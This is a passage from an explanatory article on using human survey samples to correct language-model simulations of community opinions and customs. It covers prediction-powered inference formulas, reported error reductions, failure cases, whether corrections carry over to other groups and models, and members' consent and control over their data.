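Below about 74 percent, the plain formula is less precise than using the survey alone. The tuned formula comes from *PPI++* (2023), which multiplies the model's predictions by a number, λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the survey. In the worked example, the best λ is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 56.4 percent.

### What the correction has achieved

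*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested both formulas on an American diet survey and two opinion questions, using 100 human answers each time. The uncorrected simulations were off by 35 to 86 percent on average, depending on how the researchers prompted or trained the models. The tuned formula reduced the average error to between 3 and 5 percent.

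The average λ was between 0.05 and 0.3, so the corrected estimates came mainly from the survey of 100 people. Adding the model's answers with the tuned formula made the estimates at most as precise as a survey of 114 people, but with the plain formula they were only as precise as a survey of 57 to 68 people, on average.

In a larger test, *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) combined two big American surveys with census records of over three million people. Across 83 questions about health and opinions, the best language-model predictions helped, on average, as much as adding less than 3 percent more interviews. Predictions from statistical models trained on survey data helped as much as adding about 7 to 12 percent more. Language models may still be useful for new questions that have no past answers to train on. GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings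 of their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 respondents.

A gain of 3 percent is useful to a national statistics office, but for a community that has interviewed 100 members, it is equivalent to three more interviews.

### When it fails

The profiles have to come from the community. If the 10,000 profiles describe the whole town instead, and the model predicts 80 percent approval for them, the formula gives 80 − 13 = 67 percent. The small standard error makes this wrong estimate look precise. Small communities often have no profiles on file. A trade association's register might work if it records things that affect the custom, such as a shop's size and region.

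The survey has to represent the community too. If only the more traditional members reply, the correction pulls the estimate towards their views. Wei and Zhu stress that the method doesn't by itself correct for people who don't respond. If the survey asks about personal attitudes, the method gives a more precise estimate of those attitudes, not of the norm.

Chance error in a small survey skews the correction just as bias does. In the Korean study, the true average rating of the false claims was 2.04 on a four-point scale. The four untrained simulations gave averages of 1.77, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.06. After correction with the 74-person pilot, all four were 2.11 or 2.12, which made three of them less accurate. But without the full survey, nobody could have known which of the raw figures to trust.

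The model also needs some information about how members differ. If it predicts the same answer for everyone, the two averages of its predictions cancel and the estimate stays at the survey's 55 percent. If its predictions vary at random, they add noise. Tuning limits this noise, but the researcher has to estimate λ from the same small survey. *No Free Lunch* (2025) calculates that for normally distributed data, the tuned formula beats the survey alone only if predictions and real answers correlate at 1/√(*n* − 2) or more. This threshold is 0.10 with 100 people and 0.24 with 20.

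A researcher cannot use the same people's survey answers both to train a model and to correct it. A model that has memorised their answers makes no errors on them, so the correction is zero however wrong the model is about everyone else. Krsteski and colleagues tried several splits of 1,000 human answers and got the lowest error by using 200 for training and 800 for correction.

### Why a correction may not carry over

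A correction measures the gap between a model and one group of people on one question, and there is no general reason for the gap to be the same elsewhere. Suppose a developer finds that a model's estimate is 13 points too high for one community, and so subtracts 13 points from its estimate for another. If the model predicts 60 percent for the second community and the truth is 75, the correction lowers the estimate to 47 percent and increases the error from 15 points to 28.

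Part of the model's error may be correctable. All four models in the survey of 90 societies rated conduct too harshly on average, and adding back that average error would have helped in most places. But this adjustment shifts every society's rating by the same amount, so it doesn't correct errors in the differences between societies. The three-part score that da Silva and colleagues proposed shows separately whether a correction has improved accuracy, the size of the differences between groups, or their pattern.

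The same thing happens inside a community. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted all the simulated answers about diet by the same amount, the error fell for six of the seven groups they checked, but for women it rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. If a model's estimates are too low for one group and too high for another, each group needs its own correction and enough interviews to estimate it.

*RBCorr* (2026) corrected a mechanical habit of language models, their preference for certain answer options, then reused each correction with a different model, set of questions or prompt. Most of the reused corrections kept less than 80 percent of their original benefit. This is only an analogy for correcting what a model reports about a community, but it suggests that a community's correction may stop working when a developer updates the model.

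More ambitious methods try to learn a correction that works for questions without collected human answers. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, ask a model the same question several times and train a second, smaller model to predict the human answer from all the replies, because the spread of the replies contains information that their average loses. This cut the error in population averages by up to 58 percent. The method needs human answers to many similar questions, and a community with unusual customs may not resemble the communities that supplied those answers.

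### Who supplies the evidence and who can change it

The more expensive methods also require more from the members. A two-hour interview contains far more than the answer a researcher wants, and in a community of 40 people, removing the name will not hide who is speaking. Park and colleagues' participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys, and consented to academic use only. The researchers have not released the interviews or the simulations built from them. The limit to academic use has some practical effect, because three of the researchers later co-founded a company that develops simulations of people, and the company may not use the data.

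Krsteski and colleagues argue that participants should keep meaningful control over their answers, especially when a commercial provider's model processes them. How much control they can keep depends on the remedy. If the evidence is in a collection of documents that the model searches, members can correct an entry and the next answer will reflect it. Once a developer has trained a model on the evidence, removing one person's interview generally requires retraining it. A community that values this control has a good reason to choose documents over training, even if training scores slightly higher.

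Individual consent is also not enough, because a member who describes how the community deals with debt or divorce is talking about other people, some of whom may not want outsiders to know. The community should be able to keep a custom out of the collection, and a model that finds nothing on the subject should then report that it found nothing instead of substituting the majority's practice.

The people who check the evidence should not be the ones who supplied it. Officials and elders are the easiest to reach, but they may describe the rule as they would like it to be. In a trade, buyers and sellers each have an interest in how a custom is recorded. One workable arrangement is to have some members supply accounts and others answer the same questions without seeing those accounts. Where they disagree, the record keeps both versions, with the date and the kind of member who gave each. Someone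 who thinks an entry is wrong can then dispute something specific, but needs a named person to contact.
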